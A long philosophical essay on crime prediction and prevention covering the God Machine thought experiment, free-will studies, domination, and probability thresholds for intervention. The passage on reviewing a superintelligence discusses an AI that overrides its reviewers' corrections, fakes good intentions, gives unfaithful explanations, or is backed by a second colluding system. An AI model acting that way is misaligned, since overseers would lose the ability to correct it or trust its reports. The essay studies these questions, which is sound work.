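The last two systems punish the same share of would-be offenders, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 both equal 0.82. But the threat at the moment of decision is eight times as great in the last one. Greene therefore suggests keeping punishment after the crime much more reliable than punishment before it. Another remedy is to ignore predictions until a person has taken a real step, such as buying a gun. Someone who is afraid of what he might do, or of what others might predict, can then protect himself by not buying one.

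Kaiserman thinks prepunishment could still deter people earlier in their lives. Someone who expects to be punished for his crimes one way or the other has more reason to avoid bad company or deal with old resentments, and his parents and teachers have more reason to help him. But Kaiserman agrees that jailing people just before a crime would achieve nothing that a milder policy couldn't.

Greene's argument also depends on what counts as rational. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose after a reliable predictor has acted on its prediction. Under the two standard theories of rational choice, the employee should take the money, because she can see that the company has not fired her. Under some newer theories, she should leave it, because people who reason that way keep their jobs, though probably few thieves do reason that way.

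### Does being predictable make someone unfree?

A prediction that Daniel never hears about can't affect his decision. He weighs his reasons and decides as he would have without the prediction.

People predict each other's free choices all the time. Kaiserman knows that a friend who likes cycling in good weather will cycle to work tomorrow because it will be sunny, but his knowing this doesn't make her any less free to take the bus. He also points out that "can" has more than one meaning. Algy can't do otherwise if we take it as given that he will speed, but he can easily drive more slowly if we take as given only his abilities and the state of his car. The second meaning seems to matter when we ask whether he is to blame.

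Very accurate prediction might be evidence that our choices are determined, and some philosophers think determinism would make us unfree. But determinism would threaten our freedom just as much if nobody could predict anything. Even some libertarians accept that a free choice can be predictable. Lake describes the philosopher Robert Kane's view that most of what we do follows from our characters, and that we are responsible for it as long as we formed those characters through earlier undetermined choices.

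The conditional forecasts about Daniel suggest that he can respond to reasons. In the earlier example, a conversation would lower the chance of a killing from 90 per cent to 8. If it would do so by reminding him of reasons he cares about, he is both highly predictable and open to persuasion. A man whom no argument could persuade would be just as predictable but much less clearly responsible.

### How people judge perfectly predicted choices

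Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), tested whether most people see prediction as a threat to free will. Their first experiment used two stories about future brain scanners that predict every decision perfectly. In one, scientists could only predict what a woman called Jill would do, while in the other they could also change it. Most participants thought prediction left her free and responsible but manipulation did not. The results were similar when the researchers emphasised that the mind depends entirely on the brain, and when they replaced the scanners with mind-readers.

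In a companion study, *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson asked students to imagine that Jill wears a scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Scientists use it to predict how she will vote before she is aware of deciding. They also predict her last-second changes of mind when she tries to trick them. Of the 122 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 91 per cent agreed that she voted of her own free will and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12 per cent thought that such a scanner would mean people had no free will.

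Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, repeated the first experiment with the same two stories and analysed answers from 102 American adults. The main result replicated. When the scientists in the story only predicted Jill's vote, 94 per cent of participants said she chose freely, compared with none when the scientists manipulated it.

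But Rose and colleagues also asked whether Jill could have done something else. Among those who thought she chose freely in the prediction story, 69 per cent said she could have voted differently even after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, and 84 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. The researchers conclude that many participants had not really accepted that the prediction was perfect. They may have imagined a very good forecaster who could still be wrong.

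These participants may have meant only that Jill had the *ability* to vote differently, which is compatible with perfect prediction. Another of the team's experiments makes that explanation less likely. Participants read that scientists had correctly predicted which hand Jill would use to press a button. They then imagined the universe starting again from just before her decision, with everything the same. On average, they gave her a 33 per cent chance of using the other hand. The story didn't strictly rule this out, but the result suggests that many people find it hard to imagine a choice that is certain in advance.

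These studies are therefore good evidence that people consider someone free when others predict her choices very well, but weaker evidence of what they would think if they truly believed the predictions could not fail. The studies also concern votes and button presses, so people might judge a killing differently. Participants' answers about manipulation were much clearer. Most of them would probably consider Daniel free however well a system predicted his actions, but not if it altered his brain to keep him at home on Friday.

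## Would a machine that blocks only grave wrongs leave people free?

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine a machine that would keep Daniel at home on Friday by altering his brain. They argue that the machine would be a good thing because people whose brains it never altered would still act freely, and the lives it saved would be worth more than the freedom that would-be killers lost.

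### The God Machine

Their story takes place in 2050. Engineers have modified people's neurons so that a worldwide network can read them, and a computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can change any of these within nanoseconds. When someone forms the intention to murder and it becomes inevitable that he will act on it, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". It doesn't intervene to stop small lies or infidelity.

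The would-be murderer doesn't notice the intervention. He feels what seems to be his own revulsion at killing an innocent person, and attributes it to a good moral education. People know that the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes.

In the thought experiment, the machine seldom has to intervene, because drugs and other treatments have made most people more altruistic and fair-minded. Some people value complete freedom so much that they take extra classes and therapy to get rid of their remaining evil intentions. Savulescu and Persson think these "freedom lovers" stay completely free, because the machine never has reason to intervene in their lives. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, doubts this, since even a freedom lover could not do anything gravely wrong while the machine was running.

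The machine blocks only acts that would once have sent someone to prison, so the prisons close. A later paper, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), gives murder, torture and rape as examples of what it would block, and petty theft and tax evasion as examples of what it would allow. These examples don't quite match the prison standard, because people do go to prison for tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu limit the machine to grave wrongs because they think that interfering with someone's freedom is always bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

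On Monday the machine would do nothing to Daniel, even if it could predict what he would do on Friday. About one in ten men with his forecast would drop the idea by themselves. Detention on Monday would hold these men too, but the machine would leave them alone. It therefore largely avoids the objection that Daniel should have the chance to decide against the crime. In the 2016 version, however, the machine may also act when someone is only *about to* decide, so it still relies on a prediction, though over a very short time.

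### The intervener who never acts

The argument that everyone else stays free comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not intervene. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make Jones decide to do it, perhaps by controlling Jones's brain directly. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

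Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. Frankfurt thought Jones was still fully responsible, since Black played no part in what Jones did. If Frankfurt is right, philosophers are wrong to assume that a person is responsible only for what he could have avoided doing.

The God Machine is in Black's position towards everyone. Suppose that Daniel's sister has a furious argument with her husband but never thinks of hurting him. The machine monitors her but does not intervene, and she leaves him unharmed for the same reasons she would have had without it. Persson and Savulescu conclude that she acts just as freely and deserves just as much credit, because her freedom and credit depend on how she actually reached her decision.

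Critics of Frankfurt, including David Widerker and Robert Kane, have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision was already settled, and libertarians won't agree that Jones was free to begin with. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still decide differently than Black expects. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the case to persuade libertarians, but it matters much less to compatibilists.

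The God Machine could avoid the problem by waiting until someone had decided to kill and then cancelling the decision. People could then still *decide* to kill, though they could never carry the decision out, so this version doesn't test Frankfurt's claim about decisions.

Young raises a more practical difficulty. Even if Daniel's sister deserves credit for holding back, nobody can tell whether the restraint was hers. She can't tell either, because an intervention would feel just like a change of heart. In a world with the God Machine, people could never be sure that they or anyone else had earned praise for refraining from a terrible act.

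### The man whose mind it changes

Frankfurt's argument doesn't apply to anyone whose mind the machine changes. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, the decision would have been Black's doing. Likewise, if the machine alters Daniel's mind on Friday evening, he stays at home because of the machine, whatever he believes about it.

Savulescu and Persson concede that the machine undermines the autonomy of the people it acts on, but argue that human well-being and respect for basic rights matter more. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, cites the philosopher David DeGrazia for the similar view that moral behaviour is extremely important "independently of how free it is".

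They also think that changing a would-be murderer's mind is better than locking him up for life after he has killed. It is obviously better for his former partner, and Daniel might well prefer it too. But a prisoner knows what the state has done to him and can protest or appeal. Daniel would not know that the state had changed his mind, and would believe for the rest of his life that his own decency had stopped him.

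The objection is much weaker if Daniel agreed in advance to be connected. Savulescu and Persson compare this with Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he begged them to untie him, they respected his autonomy by refusing. Daniel, afraid of his temper, could connect himself to the machine on a calm day. Sparrow, otherwise a severe critic, accepts in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that people may bind themselves in this way, within limits. But Savulescu and Persson recognise that criminals would seldom volunteer, so eliminating serious crime would mean connecting some people against their will.

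Young also questions whether it makes sense to block an intention, since philosophers usually think intentions come from desires and beliefs. An intention to kill, for example, might come from a desire for revenge and a belief about how to get it. If the machine deleted Daniel's intention but left his hatred and his belief that the gun would work, he might form the same intention again a minute later. The machine would have to keep deleting it, and by midnight he might have changed his mind dozens of times without understanding why. Removing his hatred instead would change far more than one decision.

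The idea is still intelligible. People often give up a plan while still wanting its result, usually because something else comes to matter more. The machine could give Daniel a feeling of revulsion strong enough to outweigh his hatred. But the revulsion would have to last as long as the hatred did, which might be years. A single intervention lasting nanoseconds would probably not be enough.

### The freedom to fall

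The bioethicist John Harris has been the machine's most persistent critic. He describes what it would take away with a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) and later work that the ability to do right is worth nothing without the freedom to do wrong.

Harris compares living under the machine to being in a locked room without knowing it's locked. You may be happy to stay, but you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you can't leave, but say you still stay freely. You might wonder whether the door is locked but freely choose not to check, because you want to stay anyway. It would then be odd if the lock determined whether you stayed freely.

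In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies with John Locke's view that the man in the room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to go. Both sides can be right, because Persson and Savulescu are mainly asking whether the man is responsible for what he does, while Harris is asking what he is free to do.

Harris gives several examples of people who seem to lose a freedom without noticing. Officials secretly cancel a man's passport, but he never tries to travel. A dying patient keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case the pain becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces them with sugar pills that she never takes. While a man sleeps, the machine erases his ability to speak Italian, and he dies before he has a reason to use it.

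That seems right, but most people would say these are things the victims were entitled to keep. Daniel has no right to be able to kill his former partner. A burglar who has stolen a house key also loses an ability when the owner changes the lock, but he can hardly complain. Persson and Savulescu similarly argue that a right to autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities.

The painkillers raise another problem, because people disagree about which killings are gravely wrong. Harris thinks a moralistic machine would do this to the patient. Persson and Savulescu could answer that their permanent ban covers only the killing of innocent people who don't consent. But that wouldn't settle what the machine should do about abortion or a plot to assassinate a dictator. Nobody could disobey the God Machine, whereas someone who thinks an ordinary law is wrong can break it and accept the punishment.

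Harris also objects that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from smaller ones, and quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Ivan has just described parents who torture their small daughter, so the child suffers for anything the parents might learn.

Michael Hauskeller defends a view close to Harris's in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017). He discusses Alex, the violent narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, whom the authorities treat until the thought of violence makes him sick. Alex can no longer hurt people, yet many readers feel that something terrible has happened to him. Hauskeller concludes that a world where people are free to do evil, and sometimes do it, can be better than one where nobody can.

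John Danaher disagrees with Hauskeller that moral freedom is good in itself. *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018) argues that it is probably more like a catalyst, which makes good acts better and bad acts worse. If so, Daniel's freedom would make sparing his former partner more admirable, but would add nothing good to her murder. Danaher's account seems more plausible, since it would not comfort the woman's parents to hear that Daniel had killed her freely.

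In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, the philosopher Jonathan Pugh thinks Harris conflates the freedom to choose an act with the freedom to perform it. The treatment in the novel restricts what Alex can do, since he still starts to form violent intentions but falls ill before he can act. A different treatment might change his emotions so that he never chose violence. Pugh notes that Christoph Bublitz sees little harm in stopping a murderer from acting but a great deal in interfering with how people choose.

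Pugh also suggests that Harris might consider both freedoms important because he thinks responsible people must be able to make a real difference to the world through their decisions. Under the God Machine, Daniel's former partner survives whatever he decides. His lack of influence over her survival may be a loss for him, but she would surely prefer that her life did not depend on his decision.

### Making the crime impossible

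Harris has compared living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu call this an exaggeration, because the machine leaves people free to do almost everything, much as the laws of a decent state do. They concede one important difference, which is that laws take away only the *liberty* to commit murder, while the machine also takes away the *ability*. They accept that some people will see this as a greater interference, but think the acts it prevents are horrible enough to justify it.

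Designers already take away some abilities without interfering with anyone's mind. Concrete barriers keep cars off bridge pavements, and some supermarket trolleys have wheels that lock if a customer pushes them out of the car park. Legal scholars sometimes call this practical preclusion, because it changes what people can do in practice rather than giving them a reason to behave. In Daniel's case, it might mean better locks on his former partner's door, or a gun that works only at a shooting range.

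| | A law against murder | Locks and a restricted gun | The God Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can Daniel decide to kill her? | Yes | Yes | Briefly, if at all |
| Can he carry it out? | Yes, at the risk of prison | Not by those means | No |
| Can he find a way round it? | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Would he know what had stopped him? | Yes | Usually | No |

Barriers have a large advantage over the machine because they leave Daniel's mind alone. He can still hate her, plan the murder and try her door, and if he changes his mind, the decision will be his own. He can also see the lock and object to it.

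But a barrier blocks a method rather than a purpose. If Daniel can't use the gun, he may use a knife or his car. To block every method, a designer would have to control nearly everything within Daniel's reach, which would in effect confine him to a cell. The God Machine avoids this by intervening on the intention behind all the methods. Practical preclusion works best when one method is much deadlier than the alternatives, as guns often are.

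Barriers can also prevent acts that people later admire. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama. The writer Evgeny Morozov has argued that a perfectly efficient seating system would never have let her reach that seat, so she could not have refused to give it up. This is a good reason not to use barriers to enforce every rule, but a weak objection to barriers against murder. Disputed killings, such as the assassination of a dictator, again make the line hard to draw.

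The philosopher Shannon Vallor imagines a version of ancient Athens with laws so unobtrusive that citizens hardly know they exist. They almost always behave well but can't explain why their behaviour is good. This worry applies more to the God Machine than to a locked door, because the machine's interventions are hidden. Savulescu and Persson would answer that people in their story also receive a moral education. That may be enough for most people, but a man like Daniel would wrongly take the machine's intervention as proof that his education had worked.

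### Power that nobody uses

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes freedom in a way that poses a different problem for the machine. He asks readers to imagine a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he could do nothing if the master's mood changed. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree. He calls this condition domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

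Sparrow applies this to the God Machine. The techniques that would stop Daniel from killing could also change his politics or whom he loves, and he is protected only as long as the machine doesn't use them that way. Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't help against domination, because it depends on the intervener staying idle. Sparrow concludes that the machine takes away people's freedom altogether when it takes away their freedom to fall.

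That conclusion is too strong. A police force could also do terrible things to Daniel, but Pettit does not think every police force dominates the public. Power dominates people only if they have no effective control over it, and courts and elections can provide some control. Whether the God Machine dominates people therefore depends on who can control it.

Pettit's idea also counts in favour of protecting Daniel's former partner. If Daniel can kill her whenever he chooses and nobody will stop him, he has unchecked power over her. Pettit worries about this kind of private domination as well as domination by governments. The machine would free her from Daniel's power, but it would then have power over both of them.

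A superintelligence would raise this problem even if it never intervened. If it could alter Daniel's mind or arrange his life without his noticing, he would depend on its good will every day. Like the kind master's promise, its promise to leave people alone would not end that dependence. The domination objection is therefore more about whether anyone can stop a superintelligence than about what it should do on Friday.

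Persson and Savulescu point out that many people are comfortable with the idea of a God who reads every mind. They suspect that there may be no right to privacy for either God or the machine to violate. Believers could answer that God is perfectly good, whereas a machine might malfunction. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who allows children to suffer torture is not obviously more trustworthy than the machine. But this reply gives people no reason to trust the machine.

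Sparrow's more practical worry is that governments would misuse any such technology, for example to make citizens docile. To use it safely, a society would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respected one another's rights. He doubts that such a society would need moral enhancement to solve its problems. This argument is more persuasive about war and climate change, his main topics, than about murder, which happens even in well-governed countries.

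Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a system that watches people rather than altering them. Bostrom suggests that if some future technology let almost anyone destroy a city, one requirement might be preventive policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, computers search the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide whether to step in. Bostrom doesn't propose doing this today, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. His system would leave Daniel's thoughts alone and might act only when he picked up the gun, but it would record everything he and everyone else did. Bostrom also had far greater dangers in mind than a single murder.

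### Who could review it?

Harris asks how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly could review it regularly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and if some permitted wrong became common, the case for blocking it would grow stronger. Young has warned of a slippery slope, and this seems a likely place for one to start.

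The assembly's power would have fixed limits. Some acts would always stay on the blocked list, including the killing and torture of innocent people who don't consent, and others would always be permitted. The machine would interfere if members were about to decide to change either permanent list. Persson and Savulescu defend these limits by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, and give Hitler's rise to power as their example.

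Many constitutions protect some principles from the majority. Germany's Basic Law, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity. If legislators passed one anyway, judges would strike it down in public and give their reasons, and the legislators could go on arguing. The God Machine, by contrast, changes people's minds, so it would presumably make the legislators drop the proposal and believe that they had done so on reflection. An assembly therefore couldn't properly review the machine, because the machine would control which conclusions its members could reach.

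Harris adds that a machine capable of this work would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its makers' programme. In his example, the machine decides that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineers future children to have neither. The example is far-fetched, but a machine that reasons about morality might well reach a conclusion its designers never expected. If it could also stop the assembly from overruling it, nobody could correct its mistakes.

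People would find it difficult to review a superintelligence's forecasts even if it didn't interfere with their minds. An assembly could still decide which harms the system may act on, which measures it may use and whom it must tell, without understanding how it predicts murder. But legislators who regulate medicines can rely on trials that other people have run, while the superintelligence might be the only one able to judge whether its forecast about Daniel was sound. If it intervened and the predicted harm didn't happen, reviewers also couldn't tell whether the intervention had prevented the harm or the forecast had been wrong.

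Reviewers could check some of the facts behind a forecast, such as whether Daniel still owned the gun, but probably not how the system had combined thousands of such facts into a probability of 90 per cent. The system could explain its forecast, but, as Laqueur and Copus found with GPT-5, the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its prediction. A superintelligence could probably also write a convincing explanation for a bad forecast.

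A second superintelligence could check the first one's work. If the two disagreed about Daniel, the reviewers would have good reason to wait or ask for more evidence. Agreement would be less informative, especially if both systems had learned from similar data and made the same mistakes, or had reasons to support each other. Either way, the reviewers would be relying on one system they didn't understand to check another.

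Reviewers would therefore need the power to stop the system even when they couldn't show that it was wrong. They would also need sources of information that it didn't control, since an assembly that relied on the machine for all its briefings could easily end up approving whatever it recommended. The reviewers would sometimes stop an intervention that would have saved a life, and a benevolent superintelligence that knew this would have to let them. Otherwise, people would have to rely on its good intentions, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether those were real or convincingly faked.

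Finally, somebody outside the machine has to know that it acted. Savulescu and Persson's God Machine fails this requirement because neither Daniel nor the public ever finds out. The assembly could require the machine to record each intervention and tell the person afterwards. Daniel could then appeal, but the machine would already have changed the mind he used to decide whether to appeal.

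## How confident must a forecaster be before acting against someone?

Courts mostly describe the confidence they require in words, such as "likely" or "clear and convincing", and OpenAI's test for calling the police, an "imminent and credible risk", is no more exact. A system that forecasts in percentages could use a numerical threshold. The right threshold depends on what the system would do to the person and how well that would work, so no single number suits every intervention.

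### The simplest threshold

Suppose someone must choose between one measure and doing nothing. Let *p* be the chance that Daniel kills his former partner if nobody intervenes, and *e* the chance that the measure stops a killing that would otherwise happen. Let *H* be the harm of a killing and *C* the harm that the measure does to Daniel. He bears *C* whether or not he would have killed her, so on average the measure does more good than harm if

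*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or in other words *p* > *C* / (*e* × *H*).

If a killing does 100 units of harm and every measure has an even chance of working (*e* = 0.5), a conversation that does Daniel 0.1 units of harm is worth having once the risk is above 0.1 / 50, or 0.2 per cent. Taking his gun, which does him 2 units of harm, is justified only if the risk is above 4 per cent, and long detention, which does him 40, only if it is above 80 per cent.

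The harm values are invented, but they show how much the threshold depends on things other than the forecast. If long detention always worked, its threshold would fall to 40 per cent. If it worked half the time and the harm to Daniel were greater than 50, even a forecast that was 100 per cent certain wouldn't justify it.

The threshold for a conversation is very low, at a 0.2 per cent risk of killing. At that risk, a forecaster would have to talk to 1,000 men to prevent one killing, and under the formula, 1,000 slightly unpleasant conversations are as bad as one death. Some people deny that any number of small annoyances could be as bad as a death, so they would allow a conversation at an even lower risk.

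A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may be worse than another measure. In the earlier example, Daniel's risk was 90 per cent without intervention, 8 after a conversation, 5 without his gun and 2 if he was detained until the danger passed. Subtracting the burden each measure puts on Daniel from the harm it prevents gives 81.9 for the conversation, 83 for taking the gun and 48 for detention, if the burden of detention is 40. Detention easily passes its threshold but is much the worst of the three. Compared with taking the gun, it lowers the risk by only another 3 percentage points and adds 38 to the burden on Daniel.

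### Extra weight for the harmless

So far the formula counts Daniel's loss equally whether or not he would have killed anyone. Many people think it is worse to impose that loss on a harmless man. Blackstone made a similar point about punishment when he wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when *p*, now the probability of guilt, is more than ten times 1 − *p*. That makes the threshold 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 per cent or less, while almost a third put it at 100.

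Blackstone's ratio fits prevention badly because somebody may die if a forecaster leaves a future murderer alone, whereas acquitting a murderer leaves a past crime unpunished. On the figures above, failing to detain a man who would have killed forgoes a benefit of 50. Under the ratio, needlessly detaining a harmless man would be ten times as bad, or 500. Hardly anyone would accept that figure, which is five times the harm of a killing.

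A more modest correction multiplies the measure's cost by some number *k* only if the person would have done no harm. The threshold then becomes *kC* / (*eH* + (*k* − 1)*C*).

| Measure | Cost to Daniel | Threshold with no extra weight | If the cost to a harmless person counts double | If it counts ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Taking the gun | 2 | 4% | 8% | 29% |
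| Long detention | 40 | 80% | 89% | 98% |

The weight makes taking someone's gun much harder to justify. It also makes detention harder to justify, but even a tenfold weight doesn't rule detention out, because a good enough forecaster could reach 98 per cent confidence.

### How bad is jail?

Stevenson and Mayson's survey tried to measure how bad jail is compared with being the victim of a crime, instead of relying on invented figures. Stevenson explains in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, that respondents first listed what would be hard about each experience. They then made a series of choices, such as between a month in jail and a burglary, and finally said how much jail time would be exactly as bad as the crime. The researchers asked people to imagine both things happening to themselves because they expected people to care less about a stranger in jail.

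The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were similar across race, sex and social class, and among people who had experienced jail or crime.

A month's detention would therefore have to prevent 30 burglaries, ten robberies or one serious assault to outweigh the harm to the detainee. In the formula, the harm of a serious assault equals 30 days in jail. If detention always prevents the assault, the risk of one must be above *d*/30 to justify *d* days. For two weeks, that threshold is 47 per cent. This is close to the figure in The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, where Mayson and Stevenson suggest that a 50 per cent chance of a serious assault within two weeks might justify two weeks in jail.

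Existing risk tools fall far short of this level of confidence. In studies of one widely used tool, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5 per cent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose danger justifies detention.

The method's inventors acknowledge its limits in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*. It leaves out harm to families and neighbourhoods, and people may be bad at imagining jail or an assault. The answers may also depend on who is asked and how. Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who developed the same method independently, found that women were more willing than men to suffer an attack rather than go to prison, but Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference.

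The survey's most important limit for Daniel is that it left out murder. Stevenson and Mayson thought including it would be pointless, since almost everyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. If a lifetime means 40 years and every day in jail is equally bad, holding Daniel for five days would be worthwhile at a risk of about 1 in 3,000, provided that detention was sure to work and nothing milder would. So although most current detention fails this test, a short detention could pass it on a very weak forecast of murder. Because murder is so much worse than five days in jail, comparing the two harms gives Daniel almost no protection.

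### Slobogin's sliding scale

Under both the formula and the law, a more intrusive measure needs a stronger justification. Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, makes this a general rule that the government must prove a risk in proportion to what it wants to do. He begins with the American police stop, in which an officer who has reasonable suspicion may hold someone for about twenty minutes. A survey of federal judges put reasonable suspicion at roughly 20 to 30 per cent certainty. Slobogin suggests requiring perhaps 50 per cent certainty for jail, and more as the confinement gets longer. Execution for dangerousness would require near certainty of a seriously violent crime, and even then he thinks it could virtually never be justified, because prison would protect the public equally well.

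This scale is much stricter about mild measures than the formula is. It requires a probability of at least 20 per cent for a twenty-minute stop, while the formula would allow a man's gun to be taken for weeks at 4 per cent. Part of the reason is that police stop people over minor crimes as well as murder. Slobogin considers the seriousness of the harm as well as its probability, so he might accept a lower figure for a killing, but he doesn't say how much lower.

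Slobogin's scale is also only one of several conditions. He would not let the state detain someone who had neither committed a crime nor done anything that made one imminent, however accurate the prediction. He gives the example of a psychopath whose gang is committed to defending its territory. Officials might be very sure that this man will soon be violent, but they would still have to wait for such conduct. Otherwise, Slobogin argues, they could detain people on a whim, and law-abiding people would feel pressure to avoid anything a forecaster might associate with risk, however innocent. He would therefore not allow Daniel to be jailed on Monday, even though Daniel's 90 per cent is well above the figure for jail.

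In *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process* (1986), Albert Alschuler rejects weighing the public interest against the individual's. He argues that no public interest, however important, can justify preventive detention without significant proof of past wrongdoing or of an inability to control one's behaviour. On this view, raising the forecast from 90 to 99.9 per cent would not justify detention without that proof.

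### Can a high probability be the wrong kind of evidence?

Cases about the past provide another argument against relying on a number. Thomson imagines that Tice and Simonson both hate a man, Summers, and follow him on a hunting trip without knowing of each other's plans. Tice fires 95 pellets at him and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95 per cent, which most of the judges in the survey would have considered enough. Yet most people would be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

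Thomson thinks people feel the lack of individualised evidence here, meaning evidence with the right causal connection to the fact in question. Her other example is a car accident caused by a taxi in a town where six taxis in ten belong to Red Cab. That proportion doesn't help explain why this particular taxi was or wasn't red. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what he saw. Individualised evidence can also be a cause of the fact instead of an effect. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident.

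In Thomson's view, a jury that convicts on numbers alone can be right only by luck. She compares it to someone who knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery. He has good reason to believe that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and wouldn't even if there were a million tickets. Someone who has discovered that the seller destroyed Bert's ticket stubs before the draw has a much better claim to know. Thomson suggests that just punishment requires something like this guarantee. She concedes that individualised evidence can be less reliable than statistics, since witnesses make mistakes, but argues that it offers something other than a higher probability.

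Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject Thomson's causal theory of knowledge but try to explain the same unease. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets and believe, because of the odds, that you have lost. You would believe this even if you had won. If you instead believe it because you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you probably would not have believed it had you won. Only the second belief is sensitive, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

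Enoch and colleagues then ask why a court should care whether evidence is sensitive. They imagine someone choosing a legal system for their children. One system convicts only on sensitive evidence, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. They think anyone who chose the first would be making a fetish of knowledge. This is a strong reply to Thomson, because refusing to use good statistics means accepting more mistakes. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, similarly argues that such reasons about knowledge don't straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

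Enoch and colleagues defend some caution about statistics with a practical argument adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium and only ten have bought tickets. If courts convict on that proportion alone, an attendee named John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Punishment deters John only if it depends on what he does. Their later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, describes their earlier explanation of the unease about statistical evidence as only a beginning.

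Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about *safety* instead of sensitivity. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre defend their sensitivity account in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) and doubt that safety has the value Pardo gives it.

Unlike Enoch and colleagues, the philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. She argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a person can know that something is probable, just as she can know that it is true. Under the civil standard, a court must therefore know that the claim is more likely than not, which requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. A court that relies on group statistics usually can't rule out that the person is an exception, and Moss thinks we often have a moral duty to keep that possibility in mind. The objection about the two legal systems applies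 to her too, if requiring knowledge leads to more mistakes. But she explains well why someone can resent a judgement based on a group even when the statistics are correct.

### A forecast built from Daniel's own mind

A superintelligence might forecast from Daniel's messages and moods, or even from his brain, rather than from the behaviour of men like him. This would largely meet Thomson's demand. If Daniel's hatred on Monday would lead him to kill on Friday, it is forward-looking evidence, like the drunken party. But she also requires a guarantee, and a hatred that leads to murder only if Daniel gives in to it may not provide one.

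Daniel's history is less clearly individual evidence than it seems. Enoch and colleagues remark that evidence of character may be a kind of statistics about one person. A record of how Daniel has reacted to every humiliation since school is about him, but it is not about this decision. The incentive problem also remains, because his history is fixed by Monday. If someone will detain him because of it, he cannot avoid detention by deciding that day to leave her alone.

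Sensitivity is harder to achieve. In an earlier example, whether the 90 per cent forecast came true depended mostly on whether Daniel happened to meet an old friend on Thursday. If the killing wasn't going to happen, the most likely reason would be that he was going to meet the friend, and Monday's forecast would have been the same. The forecast reflects Daniel's state on Monday very well but can't respond to later events that might change it. It also fails Pardo's test, since a missed bus could have made it false. To pass either test, a forecaster would have to foresee the meeting or wait until Thursday night.

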